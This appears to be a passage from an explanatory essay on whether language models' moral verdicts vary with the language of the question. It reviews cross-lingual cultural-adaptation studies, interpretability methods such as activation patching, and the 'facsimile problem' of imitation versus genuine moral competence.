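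A stricter test would check whether the model's Arabic answers are closer to Egyptians' answers than its English ones are. Vicario and colleagues compared each country only with the model's answers in that country's languages, so answers that matched poorly could still have been closer than the model's answers in another language. They also tested only one model, a small one from the GPT-4 generation. But their results are consistent with the trolley study, where how closely models matched human preferences varied by language.

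Models do seem to adapt their advice to the language of the question. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (Jain and Chopra, 2026) tested five small or medium-sized models on 20 everyday questions about subjects such as sleep, investing and job interviews. Each model answered every question ten times in each of six languages: English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. The researchers translated all the answers into English and had another model judge which of six cultures each one reflected. The judging model usually chose the culture associated with the original language.

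They also gave Qwen3-14B more than 750 factual questions about the cultures of 29 regions. Its accuracy varied with the language of the question. The test statistic, which is higher when groups differ more, was 45.5 across languages (p = 0.00000001). When they instead added various random strings of characters to the questions, it was 1.0 (p = 0.80). Changing the language evidently did more than an arbitrary change to the prompt would.

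However, none of these questions asked for a moral verdict. The answers were also consistently worse in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew, so language affected the models' skill as well as the cultural context. And at least one supposedly neutral question was not neutral, because it gave a house price in what appear to be lakhs, an Indian unit.

It also isn't clear that the models were adapting to the person asking. Word associations alone could explain Indian dishes in a Hindi meal plan. A researcher could test this by writing the prompt in Hindi and mentioning that the user grew up and still lives in Chicago. A model that used language only as a clue to the user's background should then drop most of the Indian context, while one that relied on word associations would probably keep it.

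A model might also adapt to a mistaken idea of what a language's speakers believe, and so fail to match the surveys. To test this, researchers could ask the model in English what most Egyptians think about divorce and compare its answer with the verdict it gives in Arabic. Farid and colleagues cite Ramezani and Xu (2025), who found that the ethics embedded in models didn't agree with the models' estimates of cultural norms across 75 countries. That result gives some reason to doubt that models' verdicts simply follow their beliefs about each culture.

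### Concepts inside the model

Shared concepts and word associations can produce the same verdicts, so some of the best evidence might come from inside the models. Most of the work Labat and colleagues review on this subject concerns factual knowledge. Researchers want to know whether a model stores a fact once for all languages or separately for each.

One of their methods, activation patching, copies some of the model's internal numbers from one run into another to see whether the answer changes. Another, vocabulary projection, shows which output words are most likely partway through the model's processing.

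Some researchers using these methods have concluded that a model first represents a fact in an abstract form, and its later layers then put it into the words of a particular language. Others think languages share much less. Qi and colleagues (2023) locate the sharing at the level of individual words, and Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) found memorization patterns specific to each language.

These results are weak evidence about moral judgment. A model could have a single representation of unfairness and still give it twice as much weight in English as in Chinese. Shared representations would therefore be evidence against separate word associations for each language, but they wouldn't rule out several sets of values.

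Oh and Demberg mention one result about morality. Schramowski and colleagues found a "moral direction" in the internal representations of models such as GPT-3. A phrase's position along this direction corresponded well with people's judgments of how socially acceptable the phrase was. This suggests that the models represented something about moral approval, but it doesn't show that they used the same direction in several languages or that the direction influenced their verdicts on whole stories.

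Activation patching could test this on the paternity story. Researchers could copy the internal numbers that represent unfair treatment in a different English story into the model while it reads the Chinese version of the paternity story. If the model then judged the parents more harshly, while numbers from a neutral English story had no effect, it would probably be using a shared concept of unfairness. The researchers would need to take the numbers from a point before the model reached a verdict on the English story. Otherwise they might transfer the answer "wrong" rather than a moral consideration.

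### The facsimile problem

Even strong evidence for shared concepts would leave open the objection that a model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues call this the facsimile problem in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance, the ability to give appropriate answers, from moral competence, which requires a model to base those answers on morally relevant considerations.

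Kilov, Hendy and colleagues define moral competence more simply, as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. A good enough imitation could meet that definition, but it wouldn't meet Haas and colleagues' standard.

Joshua May, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, told UAB that current models have no moral competence, although future ones might. Familiar tests can't establish moral competence because models have already read the questions and commentary on them. He and his co-authors therefore want new questions designed to mislead a model that is only imitating. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. A model that relied on associations might condemn the case as incest without checking whether it has any of the features that make incest wrong.

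The facsimile problem applies to consistent answers as much as inconsistent ones. An etiquette book gives the same advice in English and Chinese, but it doesn't value anything. A model could likewise imitate a single moral outlook in every language. Wasson and colleagues make the same point about rankings, since a process with no moral content could produce perfectly ordered choices.

In research described by the Harvard Ash Center, models given tragic trade-offs called them difficult but resolved them almost uniformly. People who are undecided choose roughly at random. The researchers describe the models' professed difficulty as "crocodile tears" and think the uniform choices suggest a hidden hierarchy of values instead of real deliberation.

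That is a fair reason to distrust the models' expressions of anguish. But a hierarchy that reliably ranks one consideration above another is close to what people in this debate mean by a value. So the finding is stronger evidence that the models weren't deliberating than that they had no values.

Consistency is more informative when a test also includes changes that ought to matter. May points out that people usually condemn lying to a spouse, but not when the lie conceals a surprise party, and that whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A researcher could write a story with two possible reasons for the lie, two days and two languages, which makes eight versions. A competent model should change its verdict only when the reason changes. A model that condemned the lie in all eight versions would fail the test, even though its answers were consistent across languages.

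A model could pass this test by having read about surprise parties, so researchers would need less familiar cases as well. No finite set of cases can rule out imitation. Whether that matters depends on what a value is. On a dispositional account, a model that responded to the right considerations in every new case would have much of what it takes to hold a value, however it had learned to do so, but on a representational account it might still lack the necessary internal state.

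Haas and colleagues treat moral pluralism as a challenge for AI systems that people use around the world, and they don't want every model to give the same verdicts everywhere, either. According to Wasson and colleagues, Haas's group thinks such systems should accommodate several sets of moral commitments. A model that met this standard might give different verdicts on family duty in English and Chinese, and researchers would still have to find out whether it was responding to moral considerations or imitating people who respond to them.
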